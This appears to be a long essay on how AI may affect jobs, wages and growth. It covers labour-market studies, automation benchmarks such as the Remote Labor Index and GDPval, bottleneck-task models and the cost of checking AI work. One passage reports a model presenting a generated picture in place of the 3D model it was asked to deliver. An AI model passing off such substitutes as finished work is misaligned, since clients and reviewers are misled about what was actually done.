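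The evidence so far does little to settle the matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI has had small effects on productivity, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to factors that predate generative AI's spread. Acemoglu's estimate implies small effects at this stage, but so do most of the others, because all of them assume that firms will take years to adopt AI.

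### Why replacement need not mean fewer jobs

People have previously expected machines to end paid work. The Luddites smashed stocking frames in 1811, and John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930. Machines have since taken over many tasks, but most adults in rich countries still have jobs.

The strongest evidence for reinstatement comes from David Autor and colleagues, who compared eight decades of job titles in the US census. According to Esposito and Zhang's summary, Autor's team estimated that about 60% of Americans with jobs in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles unknown in 1940. A 1940 forecast of which existing jobs machines could do would have missed most of the jobs Americans held in 2018.

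A new job title does not always mean new work. A company can rename its personnel officer a "people partner" without changing the job. Estimates also depend on the catalogue of titles used. In Autor's data, titles that appeared during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of labour in 2000, but the economist Jeffrey Lin used a different baseline and got 4.4%. Both figures are still large enough to matter over several decades.

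Esposito and Zhang also calculate that job titles added since 1990 accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers in 2018, while occupations that lagged behind overall employment growth fell short by 29.6 million. New work therefore exceeded lost work by only about 9%. If only occupations that shrank in absolute terms count as losses, the ratio of new to lost work is nearly three to one. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this is an accounting exercise, and it does not show that technology caused either the gains or the losses.

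They then build a model of how AI might affect both. AI makes existing products cheaper to produce, which saves labour, and makes new products easier to start, which eventually creates work. Paid hours recover only if extra sales, the upkeep of additional products and the hiring of staff to develop them together create enough work to cover the hours saved. The house-survey firm met this condition through extra sales and its follow-up visits.

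In their simulations, AI's computing efficiency rises by 50% and the effort of starting a new project falls by 25%. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once and firms need time to find more customers, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6% and take about three years to recover. If the gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only 0.23% and are 0.32% above their starting level after fifteen years. Esposito and Zhang find no clear effect of AI in payroll data up to early 2026, but changes as small as those in the slower case could not be told apart from no effect in those data.

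Persistently lower hours can also be benign, because people may choose to work less when they are richer. In a version of the model where this effect is stronger, hours are still 0.57% lower after fifteen years, but consumption is 5.5% higher.

Both authors work for micro1, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work for people. But their model is explicit enough to check. Its most important assumption for the automation argument is that whenever AI does a task that used to take a person an hour, someone still spends 12 minutes on review. If AI did every production task, each product would still need a fifth of the old labour, so a fivefold increase in output would restore all the hours. Without review, no increase in output could restore them, and people would be left with only maintaining products and developing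 new ones, which the model also assumes only people do.

### When the pattern would break

The pattern could break if AI replaces work faster than new work appears. In Song's model, the paid work left for people is (1 − α) × L, where L is the total amount of work and α is the share that AI does. When α rises from 20% to 60%, the share left for people halves, so the total has to double to keep everyone employed. When α rises from 60% to 90%, the total has to quadruple. The last steps towards full automation would therefore require more new work than any economy has had to produce quickly. Song presents this as part of a strict labour theory of value, in which only human work creates new value. Most economists reject that theory, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

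The pattern would also break if AI could do the new tasks. The job titles that appeared after 1940 went to people because the machines of the time could not do those jobs. Databases, for example, created administrative work that the software could not do itself. A general-purpose AI might learn a new task about as soon as someone thought of it. If so, the 60% figure would describe a period when each machine did a narrow range of things, and it would be a poor guide to what comes next. This is the main reason to doubt that history settles the question, but it depends on a strong form of premise 3, because an AI that could do most of today's tasks but struggled with unfamiliar ones would leave the old pattern in place.

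Wages could fall before employment does. If a task takes a person an hour, and AI can do it with $6 of compute and 15 minutes of human review, the two cost the same when the wage is $8 an hour, because the review then costs $2. Someone who wants to keep the task cannot charge more than that. This does little harm while people can move to work that pays $40 an hour and that AI can't do. If AI can do nearly everything, similar limits apply to nearly all work, and they fall as computing gets cheaper. In one scenario from Korinek and Suh, listed in a table of predictions in *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a threshold, although everyone still has a job.

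The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, which runs only to 2030, is less drastic. According to 鲍, it assumes that AI creates almost no new cognitive tasks for people. The economy grows by as much as 15% a year, but the number of knowledge workers falls sharply, unemployment rises above typical recession levels, and capital owners receive a significantly larger share of output.

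## How much paid work AI can do in 2026

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ mostly over how many paid tasks AI will take on. Tests of today's models can show how much paid work AI already does well and how quickly that amount is growing, but they can't settle how far it will go. In 2026 the two best-known tests gave very different results. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model matched professionals on 15.8% of projects. Another model, which scored 6.3% there, matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks in the other test, GDPval.

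### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the work the professional delivered.

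In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. In another, the client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. On average, the professionals took 28.9 hours and charged $632.60 per project, but a few large projects raise these figures. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

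An AI agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it as equally good, or find it better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. Matching the professional's work is a demanding standard, since a second freelancer with the same brief would probably fall short of the first on some projects too.

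When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports successive records by three of Anthropic's models: 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8, and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. If the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The first agent's true rate is very unlikely to be above 5%, so sampling error does not explain the improvement.

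However, some of the improvement may be due to better test conditions. The first agents had one hour and $30 to spend on each project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150 and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. It also had a second AI agent that inspected its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the longer time limit and extra software but scored under 4%, so those alone did not help much.

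The July score is the latest on the leaderboard but is probably out of date. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are now at or near the top of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test professional work.

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in nine months. Another sevenfold rise would bring the automation rate to about 58% by spring 2027. I would not treat that as a forecast, because it extrapolates from two points and the setup changed between them. As a rough yardstick, though, a best rate still below 25% next spring would mean that progress had slowed considerably.

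### Longer projects are not harder

METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that this does not hold for the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours freelancers reported for a project increased. Current models still cannot transcribe music or playtest a video game well, though a skilled person can do either fairly quickly. They take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

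Whether AI can do a freelance project depends more on the kind of work than on how long the project takes. A 27-hour time horizon on software tasks therefore does not mean that AI can do half of all 27-hour freelance projects, and employers cannot expect AI to take over short jobs first and then longer ones.

In the first round of tests, the most common reason for failure was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of failed projects. Another 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. In some, a house's design changed from one picture to the next. The newer models make subtler mistakes. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was an untextured, misshapen block.

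### Why people still have to check

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers adjusted its strictness until it agreed with human evaluators about four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two models they had not used for this adjustment.

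| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking relative progress. But judging this work properly requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry, and current agents are poor at using such software.

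This affects costs as well as measurement. Under the adoption rule, the time people spend on review often matters more to a firm than the price of computing. A firm that tries to save that time by having one AI check another could end up accepting bad work. The problem also gets worse as models improve, because better models make mistakes that are harder to see.

Failed attempts cost money too. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on each of the 240 projects, the bill would have been $36,000, while its 38 successes, at the average price of a project, would have replaced about $24,000 of freelance fees. The real bill was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, and a sensible client would soon learn which projects were not worth trying. Still, a model that can complete 15.8% of the projects may not be a cheap way to get them done.

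### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of tasks that involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. From the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, the researchers picked the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital tasks. These 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, film editors, estate agents and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average.

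In one task, the AI plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. It has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that shows colleagues how to take reservations for the club's guest accommodation.

An expert in the occupation then reads the request and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI. Each comparison takes over an hour. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. The blinding is imperfect because models have recognisable habits (Grok, for example, occasionally called itself Grok). Human experts also agree with one another only 71% of the time.

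The best model in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so experts preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the latest figure, 84.9% in April.

For its July release, OpenAI switched to a version of the test by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models with each other and not with people (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Fable 5 is 266 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on this version, which on the usual scale for such ratings means the judge would prefer Fable 5's work about four times in five. The best models would therefore probably score above 84.9% on the original test, but the automated judge's record on freelance work is a reason not to rely heavily on the size of the lead.

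### Why the two scores are so far apart

A review from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides much of the explanation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two tests with APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers.

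| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where tasks come from | Past freelance projects | Professionals, from their own work | Professionals, who made them hard for AI |
| Typical output | Video, audio, 3D models, designs | Office documents | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People | People | An AI with a checklist |
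| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The type of output is probably the main difference. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean towards multimedia, where AI is weaker than with text. The agents also worked on Linux computers, which cannot run Photoshop or some leading design programs, so they had to use less capable substitutes. Brand and Burnham suggested that longer projects might be harder too, but the later finding about project length is evidence against this.

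Both tests are in some ways easier than real employment. Each task comes in a single message with everything the AI needs. The AI doesn't have to find the right file among hundreds of irrelevant ones or deal with a client who changes their mind halfway through, though it also cannot ask what the client meant or show a draft. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer who has never met the client, but much less so for an office worker. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

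The APEX-Agents benchmark is meant to reproduce some of the mess of real work. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes 33 simulated workplaces, each with more than 160 files on average, many of them irrelevant. In the original tests, reported in *APEX-Agents* (2026), the best model passed 24.0% of tasks on its first attempt. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 84.2%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Mercor has changed the measurement. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the main score is now the average share of criteria passed, so an agent gets credit for a partly correct answer.

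Mercor's revised test, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has about four criteria per task. An agent that met each criterion 84.2% of the time, independently, would meet all four on only about half the tasks. That is roughly double the first result of 24%, which is real progress but much less than a jump from 24% to 84%. The revised test is also stricter in one respect, because it no longer rewards noncommittal answers (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

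GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and its results on other tests fall between the two. It got 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, and 31.3% on OpenAI's own management consulting tasks. Each score covers only the tasks chosen for that test, so none of them is the share of all paid work AI can do.

The omissions also don't all skew the results in the same direction. The Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service and tutoring because they involve talking to clients. It also leaves out back-end programming, which is awkward to evaluate on a web page and which AI probably does well. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. I think 15.8% is too low as a guide to computer-based work in general and 84.9% is far too high, and it would be a mistake to average them.

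### What a high score would mean for a job

A score is easier to interpret as hours saved. Suppose a person gives a task to AI, spends r hours reviewing the result, and does the whole task personally if the result is not good enough. If the task takes T hours by hand and the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is

r + (1 − p) × T

If AI has an 85% chance of completing a seven-hour task, and a person spends an hour reviewing the result and redoes the task if it fails, the person's expected time is 1 + 0.15 × 7, or about two hours, a saving of roughly 70%. For the median freelance project of 11.5 hours and a success rate of 15.8%, the expected time is 1 + 0.842 × 11.5, or about 10.7 hours, a saving of 7% that barely justifies the trouble. Both estimates assume that the reviewer always notices bad work, which overstates the saving, and that nothing in a failed attempt is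 reusable, which understates it.

Even the 70% applies only to tasks like those in the test. An account manager at a medical equipment company, one of GDPval's occupations, might spend 15 hours of a 40-hour week writing quotes and reports. Cutting that to five hours would save a quarter of the week, but the manager would still have to find out what a hospital needs, calm a customer whose delivery is late and decide how far to drop the price. GDPval leaves out tasks like these, which involve communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

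Brand and Burnham therefore expect that near-perfect scores would change jobs without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. I agree about whole jobs, but a company that doesn't gain customers could still employ fewer account managers.

A very high score on the Remote Labor Index would be stronger evidence of replacement than one on GDPval, because each of its tasks is a complete project that a client would buy. A client who receives an acceptable animation from an AI has no reason to hire an animator for that project. Yet a 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, which Esposito and Zhang summarise, found that people still pay freelancers for tasks that AI could perform.

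### What has happened to jobs

The most discussed sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. According to Esposito and Zhang, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others. The decline was concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than augments people.

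A relative decline compares two groups, so it can be larger than the actual fall in employment. If employment of young people grew by 10% in less exposed occupations and fell by 7.6% in the most exposed ones, the relative decline would be 16%. A relative decline can occur even while employment is growing in both groups.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, repeats this analysis every month using professional profiles. In August 2026 it put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations. Job postings in those occupations were 29% below those in the least exposed. But firms that had adopted AI were growing faster than firms that had not, and the number of people in AI-related roles had risen 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% for other roles.

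Esposito and Zhang looked at industries instead, using official US data on jobs gained and lost at workplaces through the first quarter of 2026. Between late 2022 and early 2026, existing workplaces had a net job loss equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. The pace was no faster than in 2019–2022, and new workplaces more than made up for the loss. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average (a fairly large difference), the loss was 1.1 percentage points greater. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and an extra loss of nearly 5 points.

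Labour market indicators from late 2026 do not look like the start of mass replacement of workers. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, described American data as stronger than two or three months earlier, though not quite as good as in September. Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026) reported that postings for remote jobs rose 33% in the third quarter. This is somewhat surprising, because remote work is what AI could most easily take over. Most of the openings favoured experienced workers, though, which fits the trouble young workers seem to be having.

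The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, since AI sounds better to investors than falling sales, and reasons to keep quiet about it. The count also leaves out any jobs that AI created. I would give it less weight than the payroll data.

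### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because they count different groups of workers. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 2% of an industry's staff. If their number falls by 16%, the industry loses 0.32% of its jobs, which is far too small a change to detect when the standard error is 1.9 points. Both findings can therefore be right. Esposito and Zhang expect effects to appear within occupations and in the hiring of new entrants before they appear in industry totals.

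Researchers also measure exposure in different ways, so two studies can easily put the same worker in different groups. Some studies predict which tasks AI could help with. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) instead classified 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from 2024 by the work activities involved. Its scores had a strong correlation of 0.73 with earlier predictions, but that leaves nearly half of the variation between occupations unexplained. The predictions had underrated AI's relevance to proofreaders and software developers, for example.

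Most exposure measures also mix automation with augmentation. In 40% of the Copilot conversations, the AI performed none of the activities the user was trying to accomplish. For instance, the user might be repairing a machine while the AI explains the manual. Such a worker is exposed to AI but in little danger of being replaced by it. If exposure lowers employment in some occupations and raises it in others, the average effect across all of them can be near zero.

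Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose study Esposito and Zhang also summarize, used Danish administrative records and could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after workers adopted AI. Their study dates from 2025, when the best agent could do 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. When the payroll data through early 2026 were collected, the best rate was about 4%. Neither is evidence of what a model like Fable 5 will do, because employers did not yet have one.

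Finally, a fall in programming jobs after 2022 could come from either AI or higher interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Technology companies employ many programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI. These companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and many of them depend on investors who invest less when borrowing is expensive.

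Comparing age groups partly helps to separate the effect of AI from that of high interest rates. High interest rates do not obviously favour a 45-year-old programmer over a 23-year-old, but firms that need to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze hurts people looking for their first job the most. A better test would be whether the gap for young workers closes as the economy recovers. Revelio's gap was still 20% in August 2026, during a period that *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) describes as a recovery with a pause of a few months. This is only weak evidence that AI is part of the explanation, because hiring of beginners often lags behind a recovery.

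### Many sectors or a few?

AI can already help with work in many sectors. Tomlinson and colleagues found that successful uses of AI overlap somewhat with the work of most occupations, because nearly every job involves gathering, writing or passing on information. The overlap was greatest in computing, sales and administrative support, and was only weakly related to pay.

Visible effects on employment are much narrower, appearing among young workers in exposed occupations and perhaps in computer systems design, where American payrolls have declined since late 2022. Esposito and Zhang found no pattern across 72 industries. Two studies they cite estimate that AI has raised the formation of new firms in exposed industries by 10% to 20%, though these firms have not yet added noticeably to payrolls.

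However, the kind of change premise 4 describes may be hard to see in industry statistics. If banks, airlines and online shops each employ fewer people to answer calls, the loss in any one industry is small, and only a count of call-centre workers across industries will reveal it. Call centres would be a good place to look for such losses, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on a test of complex customer-service work for a telephone company.

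There is almost no evidence on how well AI can do a large share of paid work. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both exclude anything that requires physical labour. Registered nurses are among GDPval's 44 occupations, but the test covers only the part of nursing that a person can do at a computer.

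## What could keep the economic effect small

Even if AI improves until it can do most of the tasks that employers now pay people to do, many sectors might change much less than this suggests, or much later. A few tasks that AI can't do might limit the gains from automating the rest. AI might produce work faster than people can check it. Firms and governments might take decades to adjust. AI might also produce a great deal of work that never reaches a customer.

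Some of these obstacles would limit how large AI's economic effect could become, while others would only delay it. Blockchain's potential effect was small, because even a free and flawless ledger would leave most jobs unchanged. A delay weakens the automation argument less than a limit does, because the argument doesn't depend on how soon the effect arrives. A forty-year delay would still matter to anyone planning for the next ten years.

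### Bottleneck tasks

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation to do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the published version of Jones's essay, adds that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without raising the long-run rate.

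Economists explain this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of one half, a task that becomes 10% cheaper relative to another leads firms to use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. For that elasticity, output follows a simple formula:

output = 1 / (s₁/q₁ + s₂/q₂ + …)

Here s is a task's initial share of costs, and q is how much of the task gets done compared with the start. Suppose a firm that designs bridges spends half its money on drawings and half on site visits. Its initial output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 1. If AI lets it produce ten times as many drawings, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. With a hundred times as many drawings, output is 1.98. If drawings become free and unlimited, their term in the formula falls to zero and output reaches 2, the limit without more site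 visits. If drawings had made up 90% of costs, output would have risen tenfold.

The last tasks matter most. If output starts at 1, making the first half of tasks free adds 1, and raising the free share from 50% to 90% adds another 8.

Jones and Tonetti use a general version of this formula with an elasticity of 0.3, so tasks substitute for each other even less easily. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level when a share of tasks becomes free and the rest stay as they were.

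| Share of tasks that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (roughly software's share of US output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all paid labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Free software would make the United States only about 2% richer at an elasticity of one half. In the earlier invented example, halving the cost of record-keeping in every sector produced a similar gain of 1.3%, so the economic gain from an AI that could only write software would be close to blockchain's.

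The table also shows that the effect depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well. Jones's published essay estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, which it takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. The formula gives the same result at an elasticity of 0.2, but at 0.75 the same change would multiply output by eight.

Bottlenecks also occur within a single job. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a driverless car takes over the whole job.

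### Can the bottlenecks be widened?

The formula holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, but AI would free many people to do more of it. If the bridge firm's drawing staff all switched to site visits and did them as well as their colleagues, the firm would make twice as many visits, and output would be 1 / (0.5/2), or 4 times the original instead of 2. In the 90% case, ten times as many people would share the remaining tasks, and output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

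Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the people whom AI frees can do the work that is left. Retraining, say from accountant to electrician, takes years, and some people will never be good at the new work.

Inventors can also work on automating the bottleneck tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In a real economy, firms would have the strongest reason to automate the scarcest task next, because it would command the highest price. Coey concedes that this is much easier to suggest than to model. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a review by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci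 (2026), mentions an attempt by Davidson and colleagues to model it, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti do expect growth to speed up, because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In their simulations, if machines improve at the pace they have kept across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in Jones's later slides. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

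In the slower simulation, whether some tasks stay with people forever makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. Machines will eventually remove the bottlenecks that matter during that time, so those bottlenecks delay the effect but do not cap it.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that growth comes from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated nothing new after 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth. But that estimate relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum amount by which machines improved faster than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

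### If AI could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which the economy doesn't need in order to keep growing. He shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If AI did everything except repair power lines, and a fixed number of people did that, each repair would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually, automating repairs would be worthwhile even if it took an enormous amount of computing power.

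From then on, a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose replacing all human work would take 10 units of computing power. When the economy has 10 units, workers earn half of all income. When it has 90, they earn 10%, and when it has 990, they earn 1%. Total income grows fiftyfold across these cases while total wages stay worth 10 units, so labour's share of income tends towards zero even though pay does not fall.

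Restrepo also argues that total wages could not end up lower than in an economy without AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn more. But the argument concerns only total wages, so some workers could still lose badly. The zone would also need land and energy, and AI's owners might outbid it for them. And Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power, not today's economy. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

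By his own figures, this world seems some way off. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times today's capacity, which would take 16 to 23 years to reach if capacity doubled every year. The comparison is crude, since an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job.

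Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing so quickly. Annual gains in processor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, so AI could keep improving quickly even if chips improve more slowly.

### The dispute over physical work

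Walking across a cluttered room is easier than long division for people but harder for machines. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to Restrepo's model by making physical tasks far more expensive, or impossible, to automate.

In Bara's example, an economy depends equally on cognitive and physical work. AI takes over the cognitive half after 11.5 years and the physical half after 92, and workers earn half of all income in between. The gap is this long because the example assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing power as cognitive ones and that the supply of computing power grows by 22% a year. Both figures are invented. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 81 years to 23.

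If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers' share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Bara assumes an elasticity of 1, and workers keep half of all income permanently. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, workers end up with nearly all of it, because everything machines do becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. Restrepo assumes that no such task exists, and workers' share falls to zero. Who receives most of the world's income could therefore depend on whether machines can ever do one kind of essential work, and nobody has good evidence about that.

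Binder thinks no such task will last. To do every remote job, an AI would need to be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, the same skills it needs to operate a robot. He argues that the hardware is not the problem, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Using official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Growth would be slower at first, because there are few robots to build the first factories, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

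These figures measure machines, materials and energy, not GDP. Binder says the growth would not depend on whether AI could replace doctors or babysitters, so even if he is right, hospitals might employ as many nurses as before.

The step from remote work to robots is the weakest part of his case. Self-driving cars show how slow this step can be, because cars had engines, brakes and steering long before computers could control them well. Jones notes that DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will eventually grow extremely fast, but that this growth will start later and proceed more slowly than AI's own rapid progress. On this evidence, physical work is more likely to delay AI's economic effect than to cap it, but the delay could be long in construction,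 care and farming.

### Checking what AI produces

Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans explained blockchain's value partly by cheaper verification. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to AI. It argues that the cost of doing work falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking that work depends on human time, which does not get cheaper.

The time people need to review AI work could limit the gains. If each hour's worth of AI work needs 12 minutes of review, one person can oversee at most five hours' worth in an hour, however good the AI becomes. To raise that to twenty hours' worth, the firm would have to cut the review to three minutes.

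Catalini and colleagues think people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they can check these in seconds. Longer work takes longer to check. An engineer, for example, might need weeks to go through an AI's safety analysis of a bridge.

The worst case is work that is cheap to automate but expensive to check, because firms may skip the checking. Suppose AI does a $40 task for $6 of computing power, a review would cost another $10, and one unreviewed result in 100 contains a mistake that costs a customer $5,000. Without review, the average harm is $50 per task, more than the $34 the firm saves. But if customers cannot trace the mistake to the firm, it gains $10 a task by skipping the review. Measured output would rise while uncounted losses built up. Catalini and colleagues call the end point of this process a "Hollow Economy".

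They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which AI takes over. Using AI to check AI is risky because two similar models may miss the same mistakes. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index has already proved lenient.

A good reply is that people rarely check everything. Computers can check a mathematical proof line by line, factories test a sample of their bolts, and banks rely on analysts whose record they know and whom they can hold responsible. Similar methods can work for AI. Reviewing 10,000 insurance claims at $10 each costs $100,000, but reviewing a random 500 costs $5,000, or 50 cents for each of the 10,000 claims. If the sample contains few mistakes, the rest probably do too. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend better checking tools and expect companies to emerge that insure AI's results.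 They think growth could be very large if checking keeps pace.

Checking a sample of AI's work is effective when there are many similar tasks and mistakes show up quickly, but it doesn't help much with a one-off merger or a choice of research programme. So the need for checking probably only delays the use of AI in areas like claims handling, but it could be a lasting limit in work whose quality takes years to show.

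This obstacle also links AI to blockchain. Catalini and colleagues argue that cryptographic proof of where something came from becomes more valuable as AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce. For example, a camera could sign each photograph with a private key, and a newspaper could check the signature before printing the picture. AI might therefore increase demand for the kind of record that blockchain keeps.

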